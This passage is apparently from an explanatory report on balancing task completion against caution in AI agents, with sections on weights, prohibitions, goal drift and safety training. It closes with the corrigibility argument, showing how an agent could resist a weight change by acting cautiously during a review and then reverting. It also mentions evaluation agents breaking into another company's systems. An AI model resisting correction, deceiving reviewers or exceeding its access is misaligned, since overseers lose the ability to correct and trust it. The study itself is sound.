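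From then on λ keeps crossing the point where B and D tie, and the agent follows B in five of every seven rounds and D in the other two. Its average caution is exactly 0.70 and its average task score is 0.72, which is better than C's 0.60. But the procedure never reaches C, because it maximises a weighted sum in every round. If the company stops training at an arbitrary round and deploys the latest policy, it gets either B, which breaks the limit, or D, which finishes little work.

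Another alternative to weights is lexicographic priority, which puts the objectives in a strict order. The agent maximises the top objective and uses the next one only to break ties. In their reply to Silver and colleagues, Vamplew and colleagues point out that no scalar value can represent such an ordering.

With caution first, the office agent follows D, but task completion hardly ever counts because the agent can nearly always be a little more cautious. If someone added a policy with a caution score of 0.951 and a task score of 0.05, the agent would switch to it, giving up seven-eighths of its finished work for one more careful step in every thousand. An agent that put deference to humans first would have the same problem if it could always find something else to ask.

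Designers can avoid this by treating the top objective as satisfied once it reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, the agent picks C. If the threshold is 0.97, none of the five policies reaches it, so the agent goes back to maximising caution and picks D.

Thresholds can also be hard to learn when outcomes depend on chance. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent that had to reach a threshold on one objective and then minimise time. It ruled out actions that missed the threshold and took the fastest of the rest. Each choice looked right by itself, but another available policy dominated the resulting one. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, link the problem to the way the algorithm chooses actions one state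 at a time, and explore changes to the rewards and the algorithm.

Even a limit that works perfectly applies only to a score. Policy C meets the limit of 0.70 and still takes 25 of every 100 risky steps without asking or leaving a way to undo them. One of those 25 might be something the company would never have allowed, such as sending a client's medical records to a stranger. To rule that out, the company has to prohibit a particular action in a particular situation.

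### A model of competing copies

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares fixed weights, learned trade-offs and prohibitions in one mathematical model. The model follows a lineage, a population of copies of the same agent. In each generation, every copy faces the same situation, such as a request to share a document, and takes either the task action (sending the document) or the conduct action (withholding it). The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action each produce *m* new copies, and the others produce none.

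Suppose humans reward the task action in 80% of generations. A single copy does best by always taking it. But if every copy does that, the whole lineage dies out the first time humans reward the conduct action. If a share *f* of the copies takes the task action, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

The lineage grows fastest when 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.8, even though each copy then earns a reward only 68% of the time. In general, the fastest-growing lineage takes each action as often as humans reward it. The model therefore covers both trade-offs, where humans sometimes reward each action, and constraints, where they never reward the task action and its best share is zero.

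Brennan and colleagues measure every policy by its regret, which is how much less its lineage grows than the best possible one. Regret is measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, so a lineage with a regret of 0.01 nats per generation is only about 37% as large as the best one after 100 generations.

An agent that always completes its task does best in a sandbox, a test or training environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the task is done. Outside the sandbox, it dies out at the first reward for conduct. Brennan and colleagues relate this to an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when about 700 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation gave the agents a single measure of success. The researchers acknowledge that the incident does not show how the agents acquired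 their behaviour.

### The price of a violation

An agent with fixed weights can take both objectives into account. In the model, it takes the task action with probability

σ(θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The task stakes u_T measure how much better the task action is for the task, and the conduct stakes u_C how much better the conduct action is for conduct. An urgent request raises the task stakes, and sensitive information raises the conduct stakes. The designer fixes the weights θ_T and θ_C in advance.

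Large enough task stakes can lead such an agent to override any conduct concern. If θ_T is positive and the conduct stakes stay constant, the expression in brackets grows without limit as the task stakes grow, so the probability of the task action approaches 1. The agent will almost certainly share a document that nobody should ever share if the request is urgent enough. Setting θ_T to zero prevents this, but the expression is then never positive, so the agent takes the task action at most half the time, even where humans nearly always reward it. Brennan and colleagues also prove that when there is at least one constraint and a finite best pair of weights exists, even that pair has positive regret.

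Their numerical illustration has 144 equally likely situations, with task stakes and conduct stakes each ranging from 0.25 to 3 in steps of 0.25. In the 84 situations with conduct stakes below 2, humans reward the task more often the more its stakes exceed the conduct stakes. In the other 60, they never reward it. The best fixed weights, 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct, have a regret of 0.074 nats per generation. With these weights and conduct stakes of 2.5, the agent takes the forbidden action more often than not once the task stakes exceed 3.4, which is just beyond the illustration's range. At conduct stakes of 2, the threshold is only about 2.7, which is within the range.

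This argument applies to any agent, evolved or not, whose odds of acting follow a fixed weighted sum of stakes that can grow without limit. In the MODPO example, equal weights made the office agent less likely to delete the folder, but they would make it more likely to do so if deletion were better by 3 on the task instead of 1.

The argument is weaker if the task stakes have a maximum. A designer can then choose weights that make the agent more likely to keep each constraint than to violate it, even at the highest stakes. In the illustration, the weight on conduct would have to be 1.5 times the weight on the task, up from about 1.37. But the agent would still violate some constraints almost half the time near the top of the range, and it would turn down more of the tasks that humans want done. Brennan and colleagues also say explicitly that their result is limited to fixed linear weights.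 A reward model trained on human judgements can learn to give a forbidden action a low score whatever the task is worth.

### Learning the trade-off, and unlearning it

The alternative is an agent that counts. For each situation it records how often the situation has come up, *n*, and how often humans rewarded the task, *k*. It then takes the task action with probability

(1 + k) / (2 + n)

The added 1 and 2 are a mild prior, a starting assumption that sets the probability at one half before any experience. When humans supply the rewards, Brennan and colleagues call the process socialization. The formula doesn't include the stakes, so offering a larger reward for the task does not make a violation more likely.

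After 20,000 generations, or about 139 encounters with each situation, the learned policy's regret was 0.005 nats, roughly a fifteenth of the regret with the best fixed weights. Its regret fell below theirs after about nine encounters per situation. Despite its lower overall regret, the learned policy broke 20 of the 60 constraints more often than the fixed weights did in one simulated run. When the task was nearly worthless and the conduct stakes were at their highest, it took the forbidden action 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.02% for the fixed weights.

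The comparison also gives the learned policy a large advantage, because it has separate counts for each of 144 situations, while the alternative has two numbers for all of them. Brennan and colleagues point out that a single score for each action could produce the same behaviour, so the difference does not come from keeping the objectives separate. The result is therefore evidence against using the same weights in every situation, but it does not settle whether one reward could be enough. A drawback of separate counts is that in a situation the agent has never met, it takes the task action half the time, however serious the violation. It can do better by using its experience of similar situations, if it recognises which ones are similar.

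What the agent has learned can also wear away. Suppose it has met a forbidden situation many times among humans, who never rewarded the task, and then enters a sandbox that always does:

| Encounters among humans | Sandbox encounters until at least half the copies violate | Sandbox encounters until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

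The last column assumes that an evaluator checks one randomly chosen copy at each encounter. A hundred times as much human experience delays the reversal a hundredfold, but delays the first violation less than tenfold. Watching more copies brings the first violation forward, and with 100 copies the 37 in the last row falls to about 4. So an evaluator can't conclude that violations are rare enough to ignore just because most copies still behave well.

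A learner that forgets has much less protection. If each encounter moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, seven sandbox encounters are enough to reverse any amount of earlier experience. But forgetting also lets an agent adapt when human judgements change, so a designer shouldn't automatically choose the longest possible memory.

### Prohibition against learning

The probability that a counting agent violates a constraint falls with every encounter but never reaches zero, and the expected number of violations keeps growing, though ever more slowly. A designer can strengthen the prior by starting the agent with β imaginary encounters in which humans rewarded conduct. The mild prior has β = 1, and an infinite β amounts to a prohibition.

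Brennan and colleagues calculated the outcomes over 139 encounters in two cases. In the first, the designer is right that humans never reward the task. In the second, the designer is wrong and humans reward it 5% of the time. Both survival columns are for 100 copies. If the designer is right, the deployment survives only if no copy commits a violation, as when a regulator shuts down the whole system after a single breach. If the designer is wrong, the deployment ends when humans reward the task and no copy has taken the task action.

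| Prior | Expected violations per copy, designer right | Chance of survival, designer right | Chance of survival, designer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 4.52 | Below 0.0001 | 0.92 |
| β = 100 | 0.87 | Below 0.0001 | 0.31 |
| β = 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| β = 1,000,000 | 0.00014 | 0.986 | 0.001 |
| 99.9% certainty that humans never reward the task | 0.00099 | 0.91 | 0.005 |
| Prohibition | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

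None of these priors works well both when the designer is right and when the designer is wrong. A prior strong enough to protect 100 copies in the first case is nearly as dangerous as a prohibition in the second.

A single reward from humans for the task ends the 99.9% certainty, and the agent then learns normally. This makes the agent easy to correct, but a single sandbox reward also removes the extra protection, because the agent can't distinguish the two. An agent that has had 100 encounters among humans reverses its behaviour after 100 sandbox encounters, the same number as with the mild prior. With β = 10,000, the reversal takes 10,099. An agent that people can easily correct is therefore also easy for a badly designed scorer to corrupt, unless its designers control which rewards it learns from.

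### Small neural networks

Real agents don't keep a table of counts, so Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks on the same 144 situations. Some networks learned to predict which action humans would reward. Others used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to repeat actions that had earned a reward. Each kind trained either on only the newest observation or on samples from its whole history (full replay). The networks spent 20,000 generations among humans and then 3,000 in a sandbox, where they met each situation about 21 times.

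| Learner | Regret after the human phase | Violations at task stakes of 6 | Violations after the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting policy | 0.0048 | 50% | 13% |
| Prediction, full replay | 0.0011 | 9% | 12% |
| Prediction, newest only | 0.13 | 8% | Over 99% |
| REINFORCE, full replay | 1.1 | 69% | Almost none |
| REINFORCE, newest only | 1.3 | 83% | 100% |

The third column is for a forbidden situation with conduct stakes of 2.5 and task stakes twice as high as any in training. The last column is an average over the 60 forbidden situations.

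The prediction network with full replay behaved much like the counting policy. Without replay, a few sandbox encounters undid everything the network had learned. The REINFORCE network with full replay had high regret because it always took whichever action humans rewarded more often, and the model penalises a lineage that doesn't divide its copies. But it was the best of the networks for someone who only wants constraints kept in familiar situations. It resisted the sandbox, probably because conduct rewards still outnumbered task rewards in its history by more than six to one. At unfamiliar stakes, it violated the constraint more than half the time.

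Another network, trained on the newest observation only, received an extra input marking the forbidden situations. At task stakes of 6, it took the forbidden action 43% of the time, compared with 8% for the same network without the marker. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because there were only five runs of each and the results with the marker ranged from 13% to 96%. Even so, a designer shouldn't assume that labelling a situation as forbidden will make a network follow the rule in cases it hasn't encountered.

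### What the model leaves out

The advice to match how often humans reward each action depends on all copies facing the same judgement. If each user judges their own copy independently, a lineage grows fastest when every copy takes the action that users reward more often. So if 5% of an office agent's many separate clients would approve of sharing a document, that is no reason for the agent to share it 5% of the time. If the judgement is shared in half of all generations and the task is rewarded 80% of the time, the lineage grows fastest when 88% of copies do the task.

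The danger of a mistaken prohibition depends even more on the assumption that an unrewarded copy leaves no successors. Brennan and colleagues also consider a version in which a copy loses only half of its successors if it refuses a rewarded task, but still loses all of them if it commits a violation. Refusing every time is then best if humans reward the task no more than half the time, so a prohibition that is wrong in 5% of cases does not harm growth. A learner in this version can refuse every time until its estimate of how often humans reward the task passes one half. After 100 encounters among humans, it completes 100 more in a sandbox without a violation, whereas the original learner will probably have committed one by the twelfth.

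The agent in the model can only act or refuse. It can't ask for clarification or pass the decision to a person, although much of the office agent's caution consists of asking first. The model also assumes that the agent recognises each situation and observes the true reward, which excludes agents that deceive their evaluators. The agent learns what its environment rewards, whether or not those rewards are fair or wise. The numbers are therefore not a basis for predicting how long safety training lasts in a language-model agent. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to measure this but have not run it.

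### Which trade-offs to make adjustable

The price of a violation is the conduct stakes multiplied by θ_C/θ_T. If an operator doubles the task weight, θ_T, after deployment to get more routine work done, every price falls by half, including the price of disclosing a confidential file. In the illustration, the price at conduct stakes of 2.5 drops from 3.4 to 1.7.

A weight is suitable when people would accept either side of the trade-off depending on the circumstances, and when one bad result is tolerable. Examples include how much detail to put in a report and how often to ask before an edit that the user can undo. An action that people would not accept for any amount of finished work should not be scored on the same scale as finished work, because with any positive weight on the task, enough finished work would outweigh the penalty for that action.

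The case for a fixed prohibition is strongest when a violation is irreversible and many copies of the agent are running. A violation rate of one in ten thousand may be acceptable for one assistant with a few users, but across a million similar decisions it means about a hundred violations. If a violation leaks a medical record, learning from it doesn't help the patient whose record was leaked. A prohibition that makes the action impossible also survives later training that rewards only the task. Brennan and colleagues note that an instruction to refuse counts as a prohibition in their sense only if the agent's probability of taking the action is zero. Removing the office agent's permission to send certain files comes much closer to that than telling it not to send them.

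But designers make mistakes, and a prohibition prevents the agent from learning about them. In the main version of the model, a wrong prohibition destroys the lineage after 20 encounters on average if humans reward the task 5% of the time. That overstates the harm for most office work. A client who can't get a file from the agent can usually get it from an employee an hour later, which is much closer to the version where refusing does some harm but doesn't destroy the lineage. When a mistaken refusal causes a delay but a mistaken disclosure can't be undone, a designer can be justified in making a rule permanent without being certain it's right.

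A wide prohibition is harder to defend than a narrow one. An agent that may never share any document is useless, and in the model a lineage that always refuses dies out as soon as humans reward the task anywhere. A rule such as "Never send medical records outside the company without a named employee's approval" forbids much less and gives the agent an alternative to refusing. It also leaves the decision to a person who can recognise a legitimate exception, so the agent doesn't have to learn one from rewards.

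Refusing a request can sometimes do irreversible harm, just as granting it can. Suppose an agent may release a patient's record only with an employee's approval. If a hospital urgently needs the record at night and that employee is asleep, the patient may die. The company would do better to add a procedure for emergencies to the rule, specify how the agent verifies that the request comes from a hospital, and keep someone on call to approve it. If the company instead replaced the rule with an adjustable weight, the agent would also release records to anyone who made a request sound urgent enough.

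## Whether the available trade-offs stay stable

A weight gives people control over an agent only if they can predict its effect. Their predictions can fail because a small change in the weight causes a large change in behaviour, or because the Pareto front has moved after a change to the model, its environment or the way people measure it. Later training for another purpose may also undo a balance that someone chose in earlier training.

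### Small changes of weight

The office agent switches policy wherever two policies have the same weighted total. If *w* is the weight on the task, B and D tie when

0.85w + 0.60(1 − w) = 0.40w + 0.95(1 − w)

Moving from D to B gains 0.45 on the task and loses 0.35 on caution, so D and B tie when 0.45w = 0.35(1 − w), which gives w = 0.35/0.80 = 0.4375. Moving from B to A gains 0.10 on the task and loses 0.40 on caution, so A and B tie at w = 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

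Between those two points, changing the weight has no effect, but raising it from 0.79 to 0.81 replaces B with A and cuts caution from 0.60 to 0.20. The weighted total rises only from 0.7975 to 0.8075, because A and B are almost equally good by the company's weights. A manager who watches only the total therefore sees a slight improvement and misses the drop in caution.

Measurement error matters most near a switching point. If B's true caution could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.62, then A could overtake B at any weight from about 0.79 to 0.81. The company can make average caution fall gradually by mixing the two policies near the switching point, for example by following A on a quarter of days at 0.79 and on half of days at 0.80. This barely lowers the weighted total, but a client whose files the agent handles on one of A's days still gets A's lower caution.

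In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024) found flat and steep ranges in a simulated computer network. An attacking program moves through the network while a defending agent tries to keep it out. The defence score penalises the agent for every machine the attacker reaches, for disruption to an important server, and for every machine the agent restores from a back-up. The access score counts the ports, or connection points, that a simulated user can reach on a randomly chosen machine. The objectives conflict because restoring a machine removes the attacker but also stops services in use.

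O'Driscoll and colleagues trained one policy at each of eleven weights and ran each policy 1,000 times. Their appendix lists eleven pairs of average scores without the weights, but the order fits their description of the results:

| Weight on access | Defence score | Access score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.1 | −733 | 2,488 |
| 0.2 | −716 | 2,699 |
| 0.3 | −741 | 3,535 |
| 0.4 | −781 | 3,218 |
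| 0.5 | −873 | 3,662 |
| 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0.7 | −1,754 | 5,181 |
| 0.8 | −2,153 | 5,262 |
| 0.9 | −2,731 | 5,449 |
| 1.0 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

The defence score barely changes between weights of 0 and 0.2. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 1,156 points of access and loses 287 points of defence, a trade many operators would accept. Raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 gains only 49 points of access and loses 1,846 points of defence. In a sample run at a weight of 1.0, the attacker ran a command on the important server.

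Raising the weight on access from 0.3 to 0.4 even lowered access, and the policies at 0.1 and 0.4 are both dominated by a neighbour. These reversals may be due to chance, since the access score is noisy and there was only one policy per weight. Whatever the cause, an operator who had these eleven policies would do better to keep four or five with clearly different results than to offer all eleven.

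Changing the requested trade-off can also have little effect. O'Driscoll and colleagues trained a single network that takes target scores as input, then gave it each of the eleven pairs of targets. It usually produced much the same result whatever the target. They suspect the environment was too random for the network to distinguish high scores due to good actions from those due to luck.

### When the front moves

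Suppose the developer updates the office agent's model, and policy B moves from (0.85, 0.60) to (0.88, 0.50), with the task score first. The other policies stay where they were. B and D now tie at 0.45/0.93, or about 0.484, and A and B tie at 0.30/0.37, or about 0.811. Three companies that use the same agent and leave their weights alone get quite different results:

| Weight on the task | Before the update | After the update |
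|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | B: task 0.85, caution 0.60 | D: task 0.40, caution 0.95 |
| 0.60 | B: task 0.85, caution 0.60 | B: task 0.88, caution 0.50 |
| 0.805 | A: task 0.95, caution 0.20 | B: task 0.88, caution 0.50 |

The update made B faster and less careful, but if the system rescores its policies and chooses again, it switches the company with a weight of 0.45 from B to a policy under which the agent finishes less than half as much work and asks about nearly everything. If the system keeps using the old scores, the company stays on B, and its agent becomes somewhat less careful without the company knowing. A developer who updates a model therefore has to decide whether to hold customers' weights or their policies constant, and should tell customers which.

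The front can also change with the environment. In an earlier version of the cyber-defence game, on a smaller network, the defending agent achieved the best possible result on one of its two objectives every time. O'Driscoll and colleagues enlarged the network to make the game harder. Customers with small and large networks might therefore need different weights for the same purpose. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also cites evidence that reinforcement learning can overfit a language model to its training environment, which is a reason to measure the front again wherever the agent is deployed.

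Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic for detecting changes of this kind between versions of a system:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here *x* is a request, and *g* is the type of outcome that a version chooses for it, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. A tester estimates D on a saved set of requests. Suppose the office agent's old version asks first on 300 of 1,000 saved requests. The new version also asks on 300, but it acts without asking on 50 of the original 300 and asks on 50 requests where the old version didn't. Average caution hasn't changed, but D is 0.10 because the versions differ on 100 requests, which the tester can then examine.

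Abbas and colleagues point out that a change may be an improvement, and that D does not capture changes within an outcome type. For example, if both versions send a file but the new one sends it to the wrong person, that adds nothing to D. They recommend scoring correctness separately and adding a new set of requests from changed conditions. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

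The formula for D treats each version as giving one fixed outcome per request, but many agents choose partly at random. If an agent asks first with a probability of two thirds, two runs of the same version disagree on 4/9 of requests, so a tester needs that figure as a baseline. D also depends on the weight. In the example above, it would be large at 0.45 and much smaller at 0.60, so a test at the default setting could miss the customers with the biggest change. Finally, a D of zero on 1,000 requests shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.3% of requests have changed, which could still be nearly 3,000 requests if the agent handles a million.

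A developer can instead restrict updates beforehand. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) call an update procedure δ-safe if the model's expected error on its old task stays at or below δ, whatever new data the procedure trains on. They look for a region around the current parameters in which every model meets this limit. In the simplest version, the region is a box with a lower and an upper bound for each parameter. If the box allows a parameter to be between 0.2 and 0.5 and training would move it to 0.7, the procedure sets it to 0.5. The guarantee then holds for any training algorithm.

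The limit concerns all the cases the model might meet, while developers can test only some of them, so the proof needs a margin. For an error between 0 and 1, the worst measured error in the region must be no more than

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where N is the number of test examples and β is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong. With δ = 0.10 and β = 0.05, a developer with 1,000 examples needs a measured error of at most 0.061. With 100 examples the margin is 0.122, larger than δ itself, so no result would be good enough.

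Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on small classifiers that take the output of frozen language models as input. For hate-speech detection, it guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original data, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on new data. The loss can be much larger. In one test with handwritten digits, a model confined to its region reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. When the researchers used some data from that task to decide which parameters to leave free, accuracy rose to 73%, but developers often don't know what the next task will be. The bounds also become looser as networks get deeper, until the early layers can hardly change, so nobody can yet use this method to certify every layer of a large language-model agent.

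Even if the method worked at that scale, it would stabilise only the scores, and the agent's choices could still change. A guaranteed caution of at least 0.55 would have blocked the update to B. But suppose an update leaves B alone and improves D on both objectives, from (0.40, 0.95) to (0.45, 0.97). No score has fallen, but D now beats B at a weight of 0.45, by 0.736 to 0.7125. The switch to D is an improvement by the company's own weights, but it may surprise a manager whose agent used to finish 85% of its work.

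### Whether a balance survives later training

Developers often train a deployed model further, usually to make it more useful. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied how this affects an agent's earlier safety training. The tests used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which an agent uses tools over several steps. One language model simulates the tools, and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

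Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that an agent can carry out dangerously. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient without giving the amount. An agent that guesses a dose and enters it in the records typically scores 3 on helpfulness and at most 1 on safety. An agent that notices the amount is missing and offers the user clear options scores 2 on helpfulness and 3 on safety. These two measures closely resemble the office agent's task completion and caution.

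None of the 19 open-weight models in Plaut's study scored well on safety to begin with, even though their developers had trained them for it. They usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut had expected to find models that behaved safely and then lost their safety in helpfulness training. Finding none, Plaut added safety training to four of the models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4.

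The training used DPO on pairs of attempts at the same task. Plaut collected 3,888 attempts from 27 models and kept only pairs in which one attempt scored at least 2 points higher than the other. Each model was trained on 72 tasks and tested on the other 72. One language model scored the training attempts, and a different one scored the test results.

There were five training orders: safety only, helpfulness only, safety then helpfulness, helpfulness then safety, and both together. Averaging Plaut's published scores over the four models and both evaluators, with the weaker of two closeness penalties (β = 0.05), gives:

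| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Both together | 1.67 | 2.13 |

Plaut measures persistence, the share of an earlier training effect that survives later training for another objective. For safety it is

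(safety after S then H − safety after H only) / (safety after S only − safety after H only)

where S is safety training and H is helpfulness training. A value of 1 means that helpfulness training took nothing away, and 0 means that it erased the whole effect. For Phi 4 the calculation is (2.39 − 1.55)/(2.66 − 1.55) = 0.76. The average over the four models was 0.84 under both closeness penalties, with single results from 0.64 to 1.05. Helpfulness hardly persisted at all when safety training came second, at 0.11 and 0.04.

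So 84% of the safety gain survived, but so did most of the loss of helpfulness. Safety training lowered helpfulness to 1.48, and the second round raised it only to 1.62, less than a fifth of the way to the 2.21 scored by models trained for helpfulness alone. This persistence helps a company that wants its safeguards to last, but it is a problem for one that made its agent too cautious and now wants to correct that.

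Helpfulness training may also have been weak. Used alone, it left average helpfulness almost unchanged, at 2.21 against 2.22. Plaut doubts that ineffective training explains the result but has not ruled it out. The rule for choosing pairs may have contributed. By the typical scores, acting rashly and asking first differ by 2 or 3 points on safety, so the rule included such pairs in the safety data. They differ by only 1 point on helpfulness, so the rule would have excluded them from the helpfulness data. If so, the models learned directly from safety training to ask before acting, but rarely learned from helpfulness training to act without asking.

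Across all the training orders, changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to a downward-sloping line, which accounts for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both objectives together produced another point near that line and no better frontier, but it had far fewer pairs to learn from (2,093 and 3,580 for the two evaluators, compared with more than 10,000 in each of the other datasets). The line describes the results of this training, not the limit of what an agent can do. An agent that first uses its tools to find a safe approach and then acts can score 3 on both objectives, and GPT-5.1, which supplied some of the training data, averaged 2.54 on helpfulness and 2.35 on safety.

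These results seem to contradict earlier work on chat models. Plaut reviews several studies in which a few adversarial examples removed a model's safety training, and one in which even harmless data weakened it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite similar evidence that fine-tuning erodes safeguards when nobody intends it to.

But in those studies safety meant refusing harmful requests. A complete refusal typically scores 0 on helpfulness in Plaut's tests, so training for helpfulness strongly favours removing refusals. Asking a sensible question scores 2, so the model has much less to gain by dropping that behaviour. The earlier models also started out safe, unlike Plaut's. Tool use is probably not the decisive difference, because Plaut also cites studies of search agents that lost safety in later training, and those agents were also supposed to refuse harmful requests. Developers should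 therefore test refusals and careful behaviour separately after each round of training, since one may survive without the other.

Plaut's study covers one benchmark, one training method and four models that were far from the state of the art. It also stops after two rounds of training, whereas a deployed model may go through many. If each further round kept 84% of what was left, about half of the original gain would remain after four rounds, but no one has tested whether the losses compound this way.

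### Drift during a long task

An agent's balance among its objectives can shift without any training because the text it reads grows longer. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this shift, known as goal drift, in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave a language model managing a simulated share portfolio a single goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails from staff and news stories about successful rivals then pushed it towards profit, without telling it to change its goal. In other runs, the goal was profit and the pressure favoured lower emissions.

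The drift score compares an agent's run under pressure with a run without it. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into suitable shares when left alone and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. When the instruction simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions, so agents drifted away from profit as well as towards it. Calling the goal their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

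In another test, agents had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to their main one. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they drifted from the main goal. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents become more likely to repeat the pattern of their earlier actions as their context gets longer.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Under the same kind of pressure, these models showed practically no drift in 30 steps. But several of them drifted when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already strayed from its goal. After reading its messages, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in this test. Companies that pass long jobs from a cheap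 model to a better one, or keep a job's history when they upgrade, could run into the same problem.

Some of the failures were partial. After a change of phase, several agents put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. Similarly, an office agent might start asking before it opens confidential files but not revoke the access it had already given to others.

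Menon and colleagues also rewrote the original instruction after 15 steps, changing the goal from profit to lower emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. If an operator writes the weights into an agent's instructions and changes them halfway through a job, the job's history may therefore influence the agent more than the new weights do. Restarting the agent with a clean history and a summary of its work so far would partly avoid this problem.

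It is hard to predict which models will drift. Qwen3-235B was one of the better models at following its main instruction over a contradictory message from a user, but it still drifted in several settings. Some apparent drift may be confusion. GPT-5-mini fell short of its goal until the instruction specified that the budget included shares it already held. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment only ten times and found large differences between runs. The effect of an inherited history was quite different in a second environment, a hospital emergency queue. None of the models in either study came out after 2025, so the results are better evidence of how drift happens than of how often it happens in current agents.

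One possible remedy for drift is to separate planning from action. *Multi²* (2026) describes a system in which one component sets short-term goals and another carries them out, and reports that this makes agents more robust to drift. The planner still has to keep the right balance among objectives, so a tester should check its goals as well as the resulting actions.

### Fronts measured on proxies

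All these tests assume that the scores measure what people care about, but most scores are proxies that are easier to measure. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes an extreme example, a language model trained to give answers that were as long as possible and harmless according to a reward model. Length is easy to count, but hardly any user wants the longest possible answer. A manager who chose a point on that front would learn how much length the model gives up for a better harmlessness score, but very little about how useful the model is.

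In the cyber-defence game, the defending agent could raise its access score by starting services that nobody needs, because extra services open more ports for the simulated user to reach. Some of the apparent trade-off between defence and access would then have nothing to do with real users.

Plaut's results show that the front can change with the evaluator even when the agents stay the same. Two evaluators scored 28 untrained models and variants on the same tasks. The front consists of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and two Qwen models when Qwen 3 32B is the evaluator, and of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 when GPT-5 mini is. Qwen 3 32B rates GPT-5.1 as more helpful than GPT-5, while GPT-5 mini rates it as worse on both objectives.

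Many of these differences are small and may be noise. The evaluators may also favour models from their own family. Menon and colleagues mention research suggesting that advanced models can recognise and prefer their own output, but Plaut did not test for this.

The trade-off also depends on how each objective is defined. Under ToolEmu's original instructions, helpfulness scores depended, in effect, on whether the agent had finished the task *safely*. Plaut removed the references to safety to measure helpfulness and safety separately. That was reasonable for the study, but under the original definition rash agents would have scored lower on helpfulness, and the conflict between the two objectives would have looked milder. Someone who wants a medical assistant may well consider it unhelpful for the agent to enter a guessed dose.

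For the office agent, a stricter checker could have the same effect as an update. If it flags steps that the old one passed and lowers B's caution score from 0.60 to 0.50, while D's score stays the same, the company at 0.45 switches to D although no policy has changed. The switch is right if the new checker is more accurate, but not if it is raising false alarms. To find out, the company needs people to examine some of the steps on which the two checkers disagree. Until then, it can treat policies as tied when their order depends on the checker, and keep the one its staff and clients already know.

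## Whether an agent will accept a change to its weights

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results on revising an incomplete objective assume that the agent doesn't obstruct the revision. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues give the best-known argument against that assumption in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, and argue that most agents would have an incentive not to.

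### The argument for resistance

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by predicting what will follow and ranking the possible futures.
2. It ranks every future by its present weights, even a future in which its weights have changed.
3. The revision leads to a future that ranks lower by the present weights.
4. The agent can prevent the revision at a cost smaller than the loss it expects from it.

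If all four are true, the agent will prevent the revision. Suppose the office agent has a task weight of 0.6 and follows policy B, which it values at 0.75. The company plans to lower the weight to 0.3, after which the agent would follow D. Under its present weights, the agent values D at only 0.62, so it would give up as much as 0.13 in value to stop the change.

Policy C is worth 0.66 by the present weights, so the agent would rather follow C than have one of its weights lowered. If behaving more carefully during a review would convince the company that no change is needed, the agent could follow C until the review ended and then go back to B.

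A change from 0.6 to 0.7 gives the agent no reason to resist, because it would still follow B. Telling the agent that the company had meant to set 0.3 makes no difference because, as Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that learns its programmers intended a different goal still judges a switch to that goal by its current goal.

### Which systems fit the premises

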